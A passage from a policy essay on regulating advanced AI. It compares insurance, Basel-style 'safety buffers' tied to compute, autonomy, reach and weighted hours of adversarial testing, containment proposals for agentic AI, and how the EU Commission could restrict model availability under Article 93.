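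Insurance can encourage or discourage candor. An insurer can refuse to pay a claim if the customer broke the terms of the policy, which makes lying risky, but refusal may leave victims without compensation. Trout also acknowledges that some insurers have encouraged customers to hide information or go through safety checklists merely to avoid liability. Strict liability would reduce this problem because a completed checklist would no longer be a defense. Compulsory insurance is therefore a plausible way to pay for some damage and add another inspector, but a poor replacement for a supervisor that can demand the test records.

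### Limits that tighten when testing is thin

A closer equivalent of the add-on would restrict how a developer uses or releases a model until the developer has better evidence. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes restrictions of this kind, called "safety buffers", for models that developers use internally. The scheme would begin as a voluntary pilot and could later cover public releases. It borrows from Basel III, the international banking rules that require more capital for riskier assets.

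The buffers would depend on three measures. One estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

Compute at risk = C × A × R

C is the computing power used in training, A is the model's autonomy, and R is its reach, meaning the share of users and other systems it could affect. A and R range from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used models. Mehta sets a minimum for R once a model is capable enough, because a confined model would otherwise score close to zero.

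Another measure is the amount of adversarial testing:

Weighted hours = Σ hᵢ × ιᵢ × αᵢ

Here hᵢ is the number of hours tester i worked, and ιᵢ and αᵢ are weights for the tester's independence and access. Full access to the model's internals counts as 1 and ordinary API access as 0.2, though Mehta stresses that these weights are placeholders. The remaining measure is a score for how consistently the model behaves safely when testers attack it or put it in unfamiliar situations.

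A developer with a dangerous, poorly tested or unreliable model would face tighter limits. It might have to isolate the model from the internet, take away some of its tools, release it more slowly or pay for more audits.

For example, a supervisor might let the careless developer offer the model to only 10,000 vetted customers until the developer had completed 1,000 weighted hours of cyberattack tests. Fully independent testers would need 1,000 hours with full access, or 5,000 with ordinary API access. The developer would therefore have a reason to give outside testers more access, and the limit would end once they had completed the tests. If they found that the model was dangerous, the supervisor would need a different limit for that danger.

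Counting hours of testing gives the developer credit for looking, because a bad result does not reduce the total. With the safety score, an honest low score would bring tighter limits, which may be necessary for public safety but also tempt developers to choose easy tests. But hours are a crude measure too, since 1,000 hours of unimaginative testing may reveal less than 50 good ones. Mehta would discount repeated tests of the same weaknesses, but somebody would still have to judge what counts as a repeat.

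Mehta expects developers to manipulate the measures, as banks have done with their own risk models. Under the latest Basel rules, a bank whose risk-weighted assets are €100 million under the standard method cannot use its own models to count them as less than €72.5 million. The AI version would use standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, and developers would disclose both the standard score and their own. An auditor could then ask why a developer rated its model's reach at 0.1 when the standard score was 0.4.

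### How would anyone set the amount?

The main objection to an AI add-on is that AI risk lacks the data and common measure that the SCR relies on. Insurers have long records of claims, and the SCR combines very different risks into one sum in euros. Nobody has a record of catastrophes caused by advanced AI, or an agreed way to add up the risks of a stolen database, a power failure and a biological attack.

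Nagaraj and Lee (2026) take the objection further in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, arguing that nothing can do for AI agents what capital does for banks. They work at the US Federal Reserve but write in their own names. A euro of capital offsets a euro of loss from any source. Safeguards are not interchangeable in this way, because hiring more people to review an agent's actions does not make a mistaken payment reversible. Some harm also cannot be undone, however much money the company has set aside.

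Their formula for expected harm shows why this matters:

Expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × reach

Severity is the size of the harm multiplied by the share that the company fails to reverse. If the company detects 90% of harmful actions and can reverse 80% of the damage from those, it removes 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the harm and 28% remains. If the damage is irreversible, all the harm remains even if the company detects every case. Nagaraj and Lee prove that, under their assumptions, no amount spent on detection and repair can bring such harm within an acceptable limit. Only prevention can, for example by removing the agent's ability to take the action. They assume that a reviewer cannot stop the irreversible action in time, so the proof does not apply where a person can reliably block it first.

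This is a strong argument against relying on reserves, but it does not rule out operating limits. Nagaraj and Lee themselves replace capital with containment, which includes narrower permissions and caps on how far an agent's actions can spread. They would identify all the combinations of safeguards that make a system acceptable, instead of setting one capital figure. An AI add-on based on their approach would require more containment rather than more capital.

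Insurers can also partly make up for missing loss data. Trout points out that they have covered nuclear accidents by studying how such accidents could happen. American Nuclear Insurers' engineers inspect power plants, and their findings affect the premium. Insurers have coped fairly well with known dangers they could not measure precisely, but much worse with dangers they had not considered, such as terrorism on the scale of September 11, 2001. Advanced AI probably poses both kinds, so a price or limit based on known dangers would give only partial protection.

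Under Solvency II, supervisors can set a governance add-on without loss data, partly by comparing it with earlier add-ons. The AI Office could build up precedents in the same way, but its first decisions would be somewhat arbitrary, and it would have no existing SCR to start from.

Mehta accepts that borrowed ratios and scores could look more precise than they are, and proposes treating them as provisional and testing them in exercises, such as a simulated theft of a model. That is reasonable if supervisors are willing to abandon measures that fail. Until they have reliable ones, a limit tied to a specific missing test is easier to defend than a limit calculated from a score, because supervisors can see that the test is missing without estimating what a catastrophe would cost.

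The Commission could try this without a new law. It could restrict a model's availability under Article 93 and state in the decision which tests the developer must complete before the restriction ends, much as an insurance supervisor must explain how to have an add-on removed. The Commission would have to show that the restriction was necessary and appropriate, which would be difficult if the only fault were a badly written report. A developer could also offer such a restriction as a binding commitment, provided it addressed a systemic risk. Neither route would clearly cover a model used only inside the developer's company, and Mehta's scheme is meant to begin with internal use.
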